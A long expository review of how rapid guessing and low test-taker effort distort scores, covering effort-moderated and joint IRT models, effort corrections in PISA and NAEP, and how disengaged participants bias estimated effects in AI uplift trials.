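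The student who skipped the ten hardest items shows how this works. Setting every *a*ⱼ to 1 and every *c*ⱼ to 0 gives the Rasch model, which keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the 30 items she tried have a difficulty of 0 and the ten she skipped have a difficulty of 1.25. She got 70% of the items she tried right, which implies an ability of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At that ability, the model predicts a score of 40% on the harder items and therefore 62.5% on the whole test, which is what she would have scored by trying. An ordinary Rasch model that counted her guesses as real attempts would estimate her ability at 0.68.

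Wise and DeMars compared their effort-moderated model with the standard three-parameter model in one study of real data and one of simulated data, both of which included rapid guessing. Their model fitted better and more accurately estimated the item parameters and how much information the test provided. Its ability estimates also had higher convergent validity, meaning that they agreed better with measures they should be related to. In *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test*, Wise and Kingsbury (2016) compared students' rapid guessing on an adaptive test with the predictions of several models. Only the effort-moderated model was consistent with what the students did.

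Treating guesses as missing answers requires an assumption about why they are missing. *Treating Noneffortful Responses as Missing* (DeMars, 2024) shows that they only have to be "missing at random", which is a weaker condition than "missing completely at random", where guesses are spread across people and items by pure chance. Despite its name, the weaker condition allows guessing to depend on things the model takes into account, such as the item and how the person did on the items she tried. Once those are accounted for, guessing must not depend on how she would have done on the guessed items had she tried.

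Suppose the ten skipped items were no harder than the rest for most people, but they were on geometry, which this student never learned. She guesses within two seconds of seeing a triangle, but would have got four of the ten right if she had tried. Effort-moderated scoring now gives her the ability of someone who gets 70% on the whole test, although the right figure is again 62.5%. The model can correct for items that are hard for everybody, because other people's answers reveal the difficulty, but not for items that are especially hard for her. Consistent with this, *Investigating the Impact of Noneffortful Responses on Individual-Level Scores* (2021) found that effort-moderated scoring reduced errors in people's ability estimates and in how tests classified them, particularly when the model's assumptions held.

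### Estimating effort and ability together

A related problem arises when a person leaves few usable answers. Many IRT programs estimate ability by combining a person's answers with the population's distribution of ability, which has more influence when there are fewer answers. Suppose that distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A student guesses on 35 of 40 items, and her other five answers alone would put her ability at −1. If the difficulty of those five items matches her ability, the combined estimate is about −0.56, because the population average has nearly as much weight as her answers.

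If less able people guess more, the population average is the wrong starting point for estimating her ability. Suppose effort and ability have a correlation of 0.6, and her effort is one standard deviation below the mean. People with that level of effort have an average ability of −0.6. Combining her five answers with this lower average gives an estimate of about −0.78. This adjustment requires a model that jointly estimates effort, ability, and the correlation between them.

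*A mixture hierarchical model for response times and response accuracy* (Wang and Xu, 2015) presents a model that accounts for rapid guessing without a time threshold. It treats each answer as coming from either solution behaviour, where accuracy depends on ability and response time depends on the person's speed, or rapid guessing, where accuracy and response time are unrelated to ability and speed. The model uses both the response time and the answer to estimate the probability of each. An ambiguous answer can therefore count partly as a guess, whereas a threshold would classify it entirely as one or the other. But the model assumes that a person is equally likely to try on every item, and that this likelihood is unrelated to ability.

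Ulitzsch, von Davier and Pohl (2020), in *A hierarchical latent response model for inferences about examinee engagement*, removed both restrictions. In their model, the probability that person *i* tries on item *j* is

*P*(engaged) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*φ*ᵢ − *ι*ⱼ)))

where *φ*ᵢ is the person's engagement and *ι*ⱼ is the item's "engagement difficulty", or how strongly it puts people off. The formula has the same shape as the Rasch model, with trying in place of answering correctly. The model estimates each person's engagement, ability and speed together and lets all three be correlated. It also covers blank answers, by assuming that disengaged people either guess or skip the item, and that engaged people never leave one blank.

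Ulitzsch and colleagues compared the two models on simulated data in which more able people tried more. The estimates were very close for people who tried on most items, but Wang and Xu's model overestimated the ability of those who often didn't. Ulitzsch and colleagues had generated the data from their own model, so their model was almost certain to do better. The comparison still shows which way the older model errs when its assumption is wrong.

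They also applied their model to 844 Austrian students who took a block of 12 mathematics items in PISA 2015. The correlation between engagement and ability was 0.59. The students left 10% of the items blank, but the model estimated that they were disengaged on 18%. The difference consists of guesses and token answers. Estimated disengagement ranged from almost none on the first item to 59% on the fifth, which needed a written answer. Harder items tended to have higher engagement difficulty, with a correlation of 0.68.

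These results may overstate disengagement. The typical disengaged response took about 35 seconds, which is long enough to read many questions. On one item, engaged answers took only about 27% longer than that. Some of the students who left an item blank after 35 seconds had probably read it and found they couldn't do it. Because the model counts every blank as disengaged, it would treat these students' lack of ability as lack of effort, which could also inflate both correlations. Ulitzsch and colleagues acknowledge that engaged students may leave items blank, and suggest extending the model to allow for this.

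The model needs a lot of data. In simulations with 250 to 1,000 people and 10 or 20 items, it gave accurate results with at least 500 people and 20 items. With smaller samples or shorter tests it sometimes failed to converge, and Ulitzsch and colleagues advise against using it in those conditions unless people leave at least 5% of items blank. Fitting the model to each of the largest simulated data sets took about 24 hours.

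Nagy and Ulitzsch (2022), in *A multilevel mixture IRT framework for modeling response times*, made such models faster and easier to run in Mplus, a widely used statistics program. They distinguish two kinds of model by how each uses response time. The models by Wang and Xu and by Ulitzsch and colleagues treat response time as a result of engagement, so an unusually slow answer can also count as disengaged. Other models use response time to predict engagement, and in these a longer time always makes a real attempt more likely. Measures of model fit can't show which kind is better, because the two kinds explain different parts of the data.

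Nagy and Ulitzsch tried both kinds of model on 637 French-speaking adults who had answered 20 literacy items in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. The better-fitting version of each kind gave very similar ability estimates, though the choice between them might matter more on a different test.

*Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (2019) flags answers using the usual time thresholds, deletes them, and then simultaneously estimates ability from the remaining answers and effort from the pattern of flags. This compromise is simpler than a full joint model, but errors in the flags affect both the effort estimate and which answers are deleted.

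Adding more signs of disengagement does not seem to help much on multiple-choice items, where people do little except read and click. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* added other records of how people worked to a joint model and found that these records contributed little beyond response time.

### How much guessing lowers group averages

The meta-analysis by Rios and colleagues is the best evidence of how much these corrections matter in practice. It covers 25 studies of low-stakes tests with 443,264 test-takers. On average, 28% of test-takers made at least one rapid guess, and 6.9% of all answers were rapid guesses. Twenty of the studies reported group scores both with and without filtering, giving 100 comparisons. The unfiltered averages were 0.13 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18). In 5% of the comparisons, guessing had raised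 the average.

This is far less than the 0.59 that Wise and DeMars found in their 2005 review. Rios and colleagues say people often miscite that number as the score loss to expect from low effort. The new figure is an average over whole groups, in which most people never guessed. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If 7% of answers are guesses and people would otherwise get 65% right, the average falls by 2.8 percentage points, which is 0.14 standard deviations on a test with a standard deviation of 20 points.

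But the 0.13 is the difference that filtering made, which equals the damage from guessing only if the filtering was correct. After allowing for other features of the studies, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations larger with examinee filtering than with response filtering. About two-fifths of the comparisons used examinee filtering, so if all the comparisons counted equally, the difference would be about 0.23 for examinee filtering and 0.07 for response filtering. Rios and colleagues think examinee filtering most likely made a larger difference because the people it removed were mostly less able, as in the 2017 simulation. If so, the true loss from guessing is probably closer to 0.07 than to 0.23, though it could be higher if the thresholds missed many guesses.

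The difference was also 0.08 larger on tests outside science, technology and mathematics. Rios and colleagues had expected the opposite, since students report less effort on science and mathematics tests. They suggest that the other tests may have been easier, which would make each guess lower the score more, but too few studies reported difficulty for them to check.

### Comparing groups of different ability

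Large surveys mainly compare groups and rarely give each person a single score. Instead, they use plausible values, which are several random draws from the range of abilities that fits a person's answers and background. Analysts calculate results with each set of draws and combine them, which gives better estimates for populations than using one best guess per person.

Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, tested four ways of handling rapid guesses in this setting: ignoring them, adding each person's level of effort as a background variable, using effort-moderated scoring, and combining the last two. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 12 conditions, varying the overall share of guesses (5% or 15%), the true gap between two groups (0.5 or 1 standard deviation) and which group guessed more. In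 each data set, both groups had 1,000 people, who took a 20-item test.

The table shows the error in the estimated gap, in standard deviations, when 15% of answers were guesses and the true gap was 1. The thresholds came from the shape of each item's response-time distribution.

| Share of guesses | Ignoring guesses | Effort as background variable | Effort-moderated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
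| Weaker group 17.5%, stronger 12.5% | −0.069 | −0.065 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| Both groups 15% | −0.112 | −0.107 | +0.017 | +0.011 |
| Weaker group 12.5%, stronger 17.5% | −0.154 | −0.148 | +0.029 | +0.019 |

Scoring guesses as ordinary answers made the gap between the groups look smaller even when both guessed equally often, because each guess lowers an able person's expected score more. Adding effort as a background variable barely helped, because the model still counted wrong guesses as evidence of low ability. Researchers who try to correct a group comparison by controlling for effort will probably have the same problem.

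Effort-moderated scoring removed most of the error. When there were many guesses, it still slightly overestimated the weaker group, by up to 0.06, and combining the two methods largely fixed this. With a constant five-second threshold, which missed more of the guesses, both successful methods slightly underestimated the gap between the groups. The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

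When 5% of responses were guesses, the errors were much smaller, and no method was off by more than about 0.06. This is because genuine answers dilute the guesses, and because the errors partly cancel, since guessing helps people who would have done worse than chance by trying.

Welling and colleagues compared two groups in a sample of 478 current and former German university students, who answered 14 reading items online without supervision. About 3% of answers were rapid guesses. Students of medicine or the arts scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than students of sports or engineering before correction for guessing, and 0.59 to 0.64 higher after the various corrections. The gap shrank because the lower-scoring group had guessed about twice as often. But the confidence interval for the uncorrected gap ran from 0.42 to 0.90, so sampling error was a much larger source of uncertainty than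 guessing.

### Choosing a correction

Effort-moderated scoring is usually the best way to score one person, provided that the test has reliable item difficulties and the person tried on a fair number of items. Joint models can be more accurate on average, but they lower a disengaged student's estimate partly because other disengaged students are less able. That is reasonable when estimating a population but hard to defend to the student. If a student tried on only five items, it is better to report no score and test her again.

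A large group's average may need no correction if guessing is rare. Researchers can check by calculating the average with and without the guesses. If both figures lead to the same conclusion, a more complex model probably isn't worth the trouble.

Comparisons between groups need more care, especially if the groups differ in ability or in how often they guess. Effort-moderated scoring with effort as a background variable is a good default for surveys that use plausible values. A full joint model is worth trying with at least 500 people and 20 items, or when people leave many items blank. With either method, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with a shorter and a longer response-time threshold.

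Small studies often lack reliable estimates of item difficulty, but researchers can still improve on the simple filtered percentage by comparing each person with others on the same items. If a student skips ten items and gets 70% of the other 30 right, and engaged people average 75% on those 30, she is 5 points below average, however hard the skipped items were. Applying this difference to the whole test assumes that she would have been about as far below average on the skipped items, but unlike the filtered percentage, it doesn't reward her for avoiding hard ones.

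Examinee filtering makes most sense for people who guessed on almost every question, since they leave nothing worth scoring. Researchers who use it more widely should report how many people they removed and, if earlier grades are available, how those people's grades compared with everyone else's. Removing people is also risky in a randomised trial because the treatment may affect who gets removed.

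## Effort corrections in PISA and NAEP comparisons

Low effort distorts a comparison between countries only if it lowers some countries' scores more than others'. Researchers have studied the size of this distortion in PISA in two ways. Some fill in the answers that disengaged students didn't give, recalculate each country's score, and find mostly modest changes. Others correlate effort with scores and find that effort accounts for nearly half of the variation between countries, but this doesn't show that effort caused the differences.

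### Filling in the answers students did not give

*Taking PISA Seriously* (Akyol, Krishna and Wang, 2018, revised 2019) contains the best-known correction. It uses the science questions from PISA 2015, the first round in which most countries took the test on computers that recorded response times, and covers 58 countries and regions. Each student had an hour to answer about 31 science questions. As in the payment experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, there was no penalty for wrong answers, so blanks suggest low effort.

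Akyol and colleagues called a student "non-serious" if at least one of these was true:

- With more than five minutes left, the student had opened at least one multiple-choice question at the end of a section and left it blank.
- With more than five minutes left, the student had skipped at least two multiple-choice questions in the middle.
- With more than five minutes left, the student had never opened three or more questions.
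- The student answered at least three questions too fast, and got a smaller share of these right than of the others.

The threshold for "too fast" was calculated separately for each country and was never below five seconds. The accuracy condition keeps able students who work quickly from being classed as disengaged.

Akyol and colleagues report that about 26% of students met at least one of these conditions, with 14% in Korea, 23% in the United States and 67% in Brazil. The overall figure depends partly on their cut-offs, each of which they set so that no more than 10% of students would meet it. In Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018), Krishna and Miyako Ikeda of the OECD acknowledged that such measures are judgement calls.

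Brazil's 67% has little to do with rapid guessing. Brazilian students answered only 0.2% of questions too fast, the lowest share of any country, but they never opened 20% of the questions. In Korea the figures were 1.9% and 0.04%. It isn't clear that the unopened questions reflect low effort, because a computer failure or a session that ended early could leave the same record as students giving up. The OECD's annex on PISA 2018, *How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?*, puts Brazil's share of questions not reached in 2015 at less than 3%. This fits the 1.9% that Brazilian students opened and left blank at the end, but it can't include the 20% that they never opened.

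The correction itself has five steps:

1. Treat every question that a student skipped or never opened as missing, however much time the student had left. Do the same for answers that were too fast, but only if the student met the fourth condition.
2. Divide the students into 72 groups, each with the same questions in the same order, because people do worse on a question when it comes later.
3. Within each group, estimate the chance that each student would have got each missing question right. The estimate uses the student's other science answers, other students' results on the same questions, the student's background, school and country, and whether the student was non-serious. Since the other answers also have gaps, the software fills these provisionally and then re-estimates each question in turn. It does this several times and averages the results.
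4. Use these chances to draw ten plausible totals for each student.
5. Convert the totals to a scale like PISA's, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 across OECD countries, and average them by country. The conversion uses the original data, so a country's scores before and after the correction are comparable.

Suppose a student answers 24 of 31 questions, gets 12 right and never opens the last seven. If blanks count as wrong, she scores 12 out of 31, or 39%. PISA ignores blanks at the end of a session, which amounts to 12 out of 24, or 50%. If the imputation gives her a 30% chance of being right on each of the seven, she gets 14.1 out of 31, or about 45%. She therefore scores higher under PISA's rule, but countries tend to score higher after imputation. This is because the imputation also fills in questions that students skipped in the middle, which PISA marks as wrong, and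 replaces answers that were too fast.

### How far countries move

The estimate that a country could rise by 15 places is for Portugal. It assumes that all of Portugal's students start trying while effort in other countries stays the same, and its baseline scores count every blank answer as wrong, which PISA does not do. Using PISA's scoring rule for the baseline, Akyol and colleagues find that no country would rise by more than seven places, and their scores imply that Portugal would rise by two.

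The table gives results from the 2019 revision. The last column places each country's imputed score among the other countries' scores under PISA's rule.

| Country | Non-serious students | Score, blanks wrong | Score, PISA's rule | Score, fully imputed | Change in rank from "blanks wrong" | Change in rank from PISA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 14% | 526 | 530 | 532 | 13th to 10th | stays 12th |
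| United States | 23% | 507 | 513 | 516 | 27th to 20th | 29th to 26th |
| Portugal | 27% | 502 | 517 | 520 | 31st to 16th | 25th to 23rd |
| Dominican Republic | 59% | 365 | 379 | 385 | stays 58th | stays 58th |
| Brazil | 67% | 400 | 429 | 429 | 56th to 51st | stays 55th |

Full imputation raises the average country's score by about 12 points compared with counting blanks as wrong, and PISA's rule already accounts for about 7 of those points. The journal version, *Taking PISA seriously*, is less favourable to PISA, reporting that the rule corrects about half of the bias.

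According to Education Week, the OECD replied that the changes in rank shrink or disappear once measurement error is taken into account. The 2019 revision supports this for PISA's own scoring. Under PISA's rule, only one of the 58 countries has a range of plausible ranks that does not overlap with its range after imputation, compared with 24 when blanks count as wrong.

The changes also largely cancel out if students in every country try harder. Only three countries' ranks would then differ significantly from their ranks when blanks are counted as wrong. The United States would fall from 27th to 32nd, though the ranges for the two ranks overlap, so the method does not support the idea that low effort explains its middling rank. Its score would rise by 9 points, well below the 22 to 24 that Gneezy and colleagues projected for mathematics.

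The share of non-serious students is a poor guide to how much a country would gain, because the gain also depends on how many questions they neglected and how well they would have done on them:

gain from non-serious students = *P* × *E* × *A*

Here *P* is the proportion of non-serious students, *E* is the share of their questions they did not take seriously, and *A* is the average gain on each of those questions. For Brazil this is 0.67 × 0.37 × 0.25, or about 6 percentage points. For Portugal it is 0.27 × 0.24 × 0.43, or about 3 points. Portugal has well under half of Brazil's proportion of non-serious students, but its non-serious students would gain far more on each question they neglected.

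These estimates are sensitive to the imputation method. Non-serious students' ability accounted for 36% of the variation between countries in this gain in the 2018 version, but only 6% in the 2019 revision. Brazil's total gain in correct answers rose from 3.6 to 6.7 percentage points between the versions. The 2019 revision seems to have imputed answers to more of the open-response questions that students skipped, which may explain some of the change.

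### Could the students have answered?

The imputation assumes that, among students who look alike in the data, those who neglected a question would have done as well on it as those who attempted it. This is doubtful for questions that need a written answer. Suppose 100 students look alike, and 50 of them know the answer to such a question and give it. Of the 50 who don't know, 30 write something wrong and 20 leave it blank. Of the 80 who answer, 50 are right, or 62.5%. Imputation at that rate credits the 20 who left it blank with 12 or 13 correct answers, although none of them knew the answer.

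Akyol and colleagues reply that the imputation will probably give no credit to a student who could not answer, but it can do this only if the student's other answers and background reveal the gap in knowledge. They also point out that students skip more questions later in a section, although later questions are no harder. This is good evidence that fatigue or boredom causes some of the skipping, but not that it causes all of it. In the 2018 version, students skipped hard questions more often than easy ones, and open-response questions most of all. Statistical models of missing answers in PISA data also suggest that being unable to answer a question affects whether students leave it blank, much more for written answers than for multiple choice.

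The method also produces an error in the other direction, because it treats slow, careless answers as genuine attempts. When these answers are wrong, they lower the estimate of what the student knows, which reduces the credit given for questions left blank. The imputed scores could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether ignorance or undetected carelessness is more common in a country.

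PISA's rule has its own weakness because education ministries could exploit it. Akyol and colleagues note that a country could tell its students to take as long as they like over the early questions and abandon the rest, since blanks at the end don't count against them.

### What a correlation across countries can show

Zamarro, Hitt and Mendez (2016), in *When Students Don't Care*, studied 311,484 students in 44 countries who sat PISA 2009. The test was on paper, so the researchers had no response times. They instead measured effort by how much students' performance declined during the test, how many questions students skipped in the questionnaire afterwards, and how carelessly they filled it in. Together these measures accounted for 32% to 38% of the variation in scores between countries.

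Anaya and Zamarro (2021), in *The role of student effort on performance in PISA*, used PISA 2015 data from 55 countries. They measured rapid guessing on the test and blank answers in the questionnaire. They counted a response as a rapid guess if it took less than 10% of the question's mean time in that country. These measures accounted for 43% to 48% of the variation in scores between countries.

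The correlation could arise even if differences in effort do not account for nearly half of the differences between countries. Students who read poorly will find a long questionnaire harder to finish and a wordy science question more tempting to guess on. Countries with weak schools may therefore have more blanks and more guessing because their students know less. Poverty or disorderly classrooms could also lower both effort and knowledge.

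Zamarro and colleagues interpret their measures as signs of conscientiousness, a lasting trait that helps students with schoolwork as well as tests. If they are right, effort and scores are linked partly because conscientious students have learned more. Adjusting scores for effort would then remove real differences in knowledge along with the distortion caused by low effort.

Their results within countries are another reason for caution. The same measures explained only a small part of the score differences between students in the same country. If low effort directly lowered students' scores by many points, one would expect to see the effect there. This evidence is not conclusive, because a single student's effort is much harder to measure than a national average, and the measurement error weakens the correlation.

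The imputed scores offer a rough test of the causal reading. If effort caused 45% of the variance between countries, equal effort everywhere would reduce the standard deviation of their averages by about a quarter, assuming the remaining differences stayed the same. In Akyol and colleagues' results, imputation adds between 0.5 points (Brazil) and 6.8 points (Sweden) to a country's score under PISA's rule. It therefore can't change the gap between any two countries by more than about 6 points, while the averages span almost 190. The true effect of effort may be larger because the method misses slow, careless answers, but it would have to be many times larger to match the correlation.

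### Boys, girls and effort

Anaya and Zamarro also found that boys guessed rapidly more often than girls, so adjusting for effort improved boys' results relative to girls'. The gap in boys' favour widened in 50 of the 55 countries in mathematics and in 45 in science, by as much as 0.36 to 0.40 standard deviations. In reading, where girls do better, the gap narrowed by up to 0.39.

The direction of these changes is plausible, and other evidence supports it. Anaya and Zamarro cite work by Balart and Oosterveen, who found that girls sustain their performance better during PISA, so boys' advantage in mathematics and science is smaller on longer tests. They also cite Soland's studies of American pupils, in which correcting for rapid guessing widened the mathematics gap but did not significantly change its interpretation.

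The largest changes to the gender gap are too big for rapid guessing alone to explain. Suppose students get 65% right when they try and 25% when they guess, and the standard deviation of scores is 20 percentage points. To move the gap by 0.40 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points, boys would have to guess on 20 percentage points more of the questions than girls. In Qatar, the country with the most very fast responses in PISA 2018, these made up 8.5% of all responses from boys and girls combined. The adjustment must also reflect something else, possibly slow but careless answering or reading ability. A boy who struggles to read the questionnaire will leave more blanks, and adjusting for those blanks hides part of a real difference in reading.

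### The OECD's own indicators

The OECD publishes indicators of effort but does not use them to adjust scores. It presents them as context for interpreting countries' results, on the grounds that PISA measures what students do on a test without personal consequences, not the most they could achieve. This definition is defensible, but it means that PISA scores partly reflect students' willingness to try, which matters to readers who take the scores as a measure of what schools have taught.

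The indicators would also give contradictory adjustments. In PISA 2018, more than three-quarters of students in Germany, Denmark, Canada and several other rich countries said they would have tried harder if the test had counted towards their marks, compared with 17% in Albania and 27% in Viet Nam. Yet Denmark had one of the largest shares of mathematics and science questions on which students spent at least five seconds. Across 70 countries, this share correlated at −0.20 with students' self-reported effort. An adjustment based on self-reports would therefore raise Denmark's score considerably, while one based on response times would leave it almost unchanged.

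Ranking countries by how much their performance declined during the test gives another order. Performance fell by more than three percentage points between the first and second hour in Chile, Serbia, Baku (Azerbaijan), Colombia, Australia, Norway and Uruguay. Finland, Singapore and Macao showed no significant decline, but neither did many weaker performers, and the correlation between a country's decline and its average score was close to zero. This fits the finding by Buchholz and colleagues that measures of engagement in PISA barely agree.

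### Did effort cause the fall in PISA 2025?

Low effort can explain a change in scores between rounds only if effort itself changed. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA 2025, according to *International launch of PISA 2025*, a speech by the OECD's secretary-general (Cormann, 2026). Average reading scores in OECD countries were 25 points lower than in 2018, which the OECD equates to more than a year of learning.

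The OECD checked whether students had become worse at sustaining effort. If they had, reading scores should have fallen most among students who took reading in the second hour. The fall was usually larger among those who took it in the first hour, and only Belgium, Kosovo and Lithuania stood out for the opposite pattern.

A second check used the quarter of students who took a version of the science test with three sets of questions in rotating order. Students in most countries did modestly worse on the same questions when those questions came later. The decline was more than four percentage points in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand, while students in Korea and Kenya did better at the end. But scores in countries with larger declines within the test had not fallen more since earlier rounds than scores in other countries.

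The third check used six questionnaire statements about belonging at school, three positive and three negative. A student who gives the same answer to all six contradicts herself. Across 23 OECD countries, slightly fewer students did this in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The most extreme form, choosing "strongly agree" for all six statements or "strongly disagree" for all six, increased most in Latvia, from 0.9% to 2.2%.

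The OECD concludes that fatigue does not appear to play a significant role in the trends. The evidence for this is good, but it does not rule out that students tried less from the first question onwards, which would have lowered their performance in both hours. The questionnaire results are only weak evidence against this, because students can vary their answers with little effort. The checks could also miss a change confined to one group. Reading scores fell most among students from wealthy families, and Akyol and colleagues found that wealthier students were somewhat more likely to be non-serious in 2015, allowing for their ability. The checks would therefore be worth repeating by family background.

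Politis reports that students in Cyprus gave rushed wrong answers to 24.9% of reading questions in PISA 2025, the highest share of any country with data. The OECD average was 8.9%. Cyprus scored 379 in reading, 82 points below the OECD average. The measure counts an answer as rushed only if it is wrong, so a country whose students know less will have a higher share even if they rush no more often.

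On generous assumptions, rushing might explain half of the gap. If Cypriot students had rushed no more than average and got half of the extra 16% of questions right, they would have gained 8 percentage points, or about 40 points on the PISA scale assuming a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With a success rate of 30%, which may be more realistic for questions that were all answered wrong, the gain would close less than a third of the gap. These figures don't explain the country's fall from 424 points in 2018, since that would require knowing how often students rushed then.

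### Rapid guessing in NAEP

NAEP's first detailed timing data came from a special computer-based mathematics study in 2011, with a nationally representative sample of about 8,400 eighth-graders. The test had two 25-minute blocks. Researchers combined visual inspection with accuracy to set time thresholds for rapid guessing. They chose thresholds of 5, 10 or 20 seconds for 64 of the 74 multiple-choice questions and found no sign of rapid guessing on the other ten.

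Only 1.1% of responses were rapid guesses, and 85% of students made none. Fewer than 1% of students guessed on a fifth or more of their questions. The usual threshold, 10% of the mean time capped at ten seconds, flagged just 0.3% of responses and seemed to miss many guesses on longer questions. Students got 21% of the flagged answers right, compared with 58% of the others. Nearly all the questions had five options, so 21% is close to chance, and the flagged answers looked like real guesses.

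At these rates, guessing lowered the average by only about 0.4 percentage points, assuming that the guessers would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. Removing the guesses had a negligible effect on the estimated difficulty of almost every question. Correcting the national average for guessing would therefore hardly be worthwhile. Some of the guesses may have come from students who were short of time, so the effect of disengaged guessing was probably even smaller.

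The researchers also gave some students an easy, medium or hard second block at random, an unusual design that helps to separate low effort from low ability. Among students who had done badly on the first block, 1.5% of those given the easy block had a response time effort of less than 0.80, compared with 2.6% for the medium block and 2.8% for the hard one. Because assignment was random, this suggests that questions that are too hard for a student can cause guessing. However, the difference probably amounts to fewer than a dozen students in each block.

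These reassuring results may not hold for twelfth-graders. Older students tend to guess more, and guessing is more common in reading than in mathematics. Self-reports help little in estimating the difference. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, reported in 2005 that twelfth-graders who said they had not tried hard outscored those who said they had tried harder than on other tests. Perhaps able students found the questions easy and felt no need to try hard. Adjusting for these answers as if they measured effort would raise the scores of students who were already ahead.

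The payment experiment with twelfth-graders is better evidence, and its gain of 5.5 points in reading shows that effort can shift scores by as much as the changes that NAEP reports. But effort affects a trend only if it changes between assessments. For rapid guessing alone to lower the average by 3 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations, the share of questions on which students guess rapidly would have to rise by roughly four percentage points. This estimate uses the accuracy figures from the mathematics study and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers could easily detect an increase of that size if they had response times from both years.

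## How disengaged participants distort an estimated effect of AI assistance

A human uplift trial measures the difference between two arms. Low effort can distort that difference even when it is equally common in both, because people who give up usually gain little from an AI system, and including them pulls the average effect towards zero. If participants give up more often in one arm than in the other, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

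### When both arms disengage equally

Suppose a trial sets a technical task that participants either complete or fail. If a share *d* of an arm is disengaged, engaged people succeed at a rate *e* and disengaged people succeed at a rate *u*, then the success rate that researchers observe is

*s* = (1 − *d*)*e* + *du*

Say that engaged participants succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with it. Disengaged participants succeed 2% of the time in either arm, perhaps because a few of them had almost finished before they stopped. If 25% of each arm is disengaged, the observed rates are

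without AI: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%

with AI: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 2% = 30.5%

The AI doubles the success rate of engaged participants, a gain of 20 percentage points, but the trial shows a gain of 15 points. When *d* and *u* are the same in both arms, the observed difference is (1 − *d*) times the difference among engaged participants.

The ratio of the two rates falls only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.97, because disengaged participants almost never succeed and so lower both rates by nearly the same proportion. The ratio falls further on tasks that people can pass without trying. If disengaged participants succeeded 10% of the time, it would fall to 1.86.

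The smaller difference is also harder to detect. A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. If everyone tries, a trial with the usual 5% significance level needs about 82 people per arm for 80% power. If a quarter of each arm is disengaged, it needs about 123. The smaller difference alone would require 78% more people, but disengagement also lowers success rates, and low rates vary less by chance, so the increase is 50%.

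Random assignment does not prevent these distortions. *In randomization we trust*, an article about trials of behavioural interventions, points out that conventional analysis assumes the effects of taking part in research simply add to the effect of the intervention. If they did, they would cancel out when researchers subtract one arm's result from the other's. In the example, disengagement lowers the internet-only arm's result by 4.5 points and the AI arm's by 9.5, because the AI arm had more successes to lose. In simulations by Welling and colleagues, equal guessing likewise narrowed the gap between a strong group and a weak one.

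The example assumes that the disengaged participants would have done as well as everyone else if they had tried, but they may be less able. If they would have succeeded only 10% of the time without AI and 20% with it, the overall success rates with full effort from everyone would have been 17.5% and 35%. Disengagement would have reduced the estimated effect by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.

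### When one arm disengages more

The table keeps the same success rates for engaged and disengaged people and changes only how many people disengage in each arm.

| Disengaged, without AI | Disengaged, with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference (points) | Ratio | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 | 82 |
| 25% | 25% | 15.5% | 30.5% | 15 | 1.97 | 123 |
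| 35% | 15% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 20.6 | 2.50 | 67 |
| 15% | 35% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 9.4 | 1.54 | 304 |

The last two rows describe the same AI system and the same overall amount of disengagement. A company that had decided to add safeguards to any model that doubled novices' success would add them after one trial but not the other.

When people without AI give up more often, the ratio is too high, but the difference is almost exactly right because the losses in the two arms happen to be about equal with these numbers. Unequal disengagement can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. If the AI were useless and engaged people succeeded 20% of the time in both arms, disengagement of 35% without AI and 15% with it would give success rates of 13.7% and 17.3%, and the AI would seem to raise success by about a quarter.

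People without AI may give up sooner because their work produces results more slowly. They may also feel that they were put in the worse group. *Effects of study design and allocation on self-reported alcohol consumption* notes that people in behavioural trials usually learn about the possible groups before they learn which one they are in, and may be disappointed by their assignment. That trial could not show whether disappointment changes behaviour, because its participants had no chance to be disappointed in this way.

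*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on giving up. In its first experiment, 354 online workers attempted 15 fraction problems for a flat fee. A randomly assigned group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and everyone could skip a problem by clicking a button. During those 12 problems, people with GPT-5 skipped fewer problems than people without it.

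The pattern reversed when the researchers took the AI away without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the other group. Some of this gap probably came from excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, since people with an AI supplying the answers could easily solve three. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, which used a pretest for exclusions, the AI group skipped 10% and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading, the skip rates were 8% and 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

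The first 12 problems resemble most uplift trials more closely than the last three do, because participants in those trials keep the AI throughout. Results on these 12 problems suggest that participants in the internet-only arm will usually give up more often than those with AI. The exclusions do not weaken this conclusion, since removing the weakest people from the group without AI should have made that group look more persistent. The last three problems are more relevant when the AI helps with only part of the work, as when participants plan an experiment with a chatbot and then carry it out by hand.

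AI users may also coast, accepting whatever the system produces without checking or improving it. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. This did them no harm while they had the AI, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. Coasting does harm when the AI's first reply is incomplete or subtly wrong and a more careful user would have noticed.

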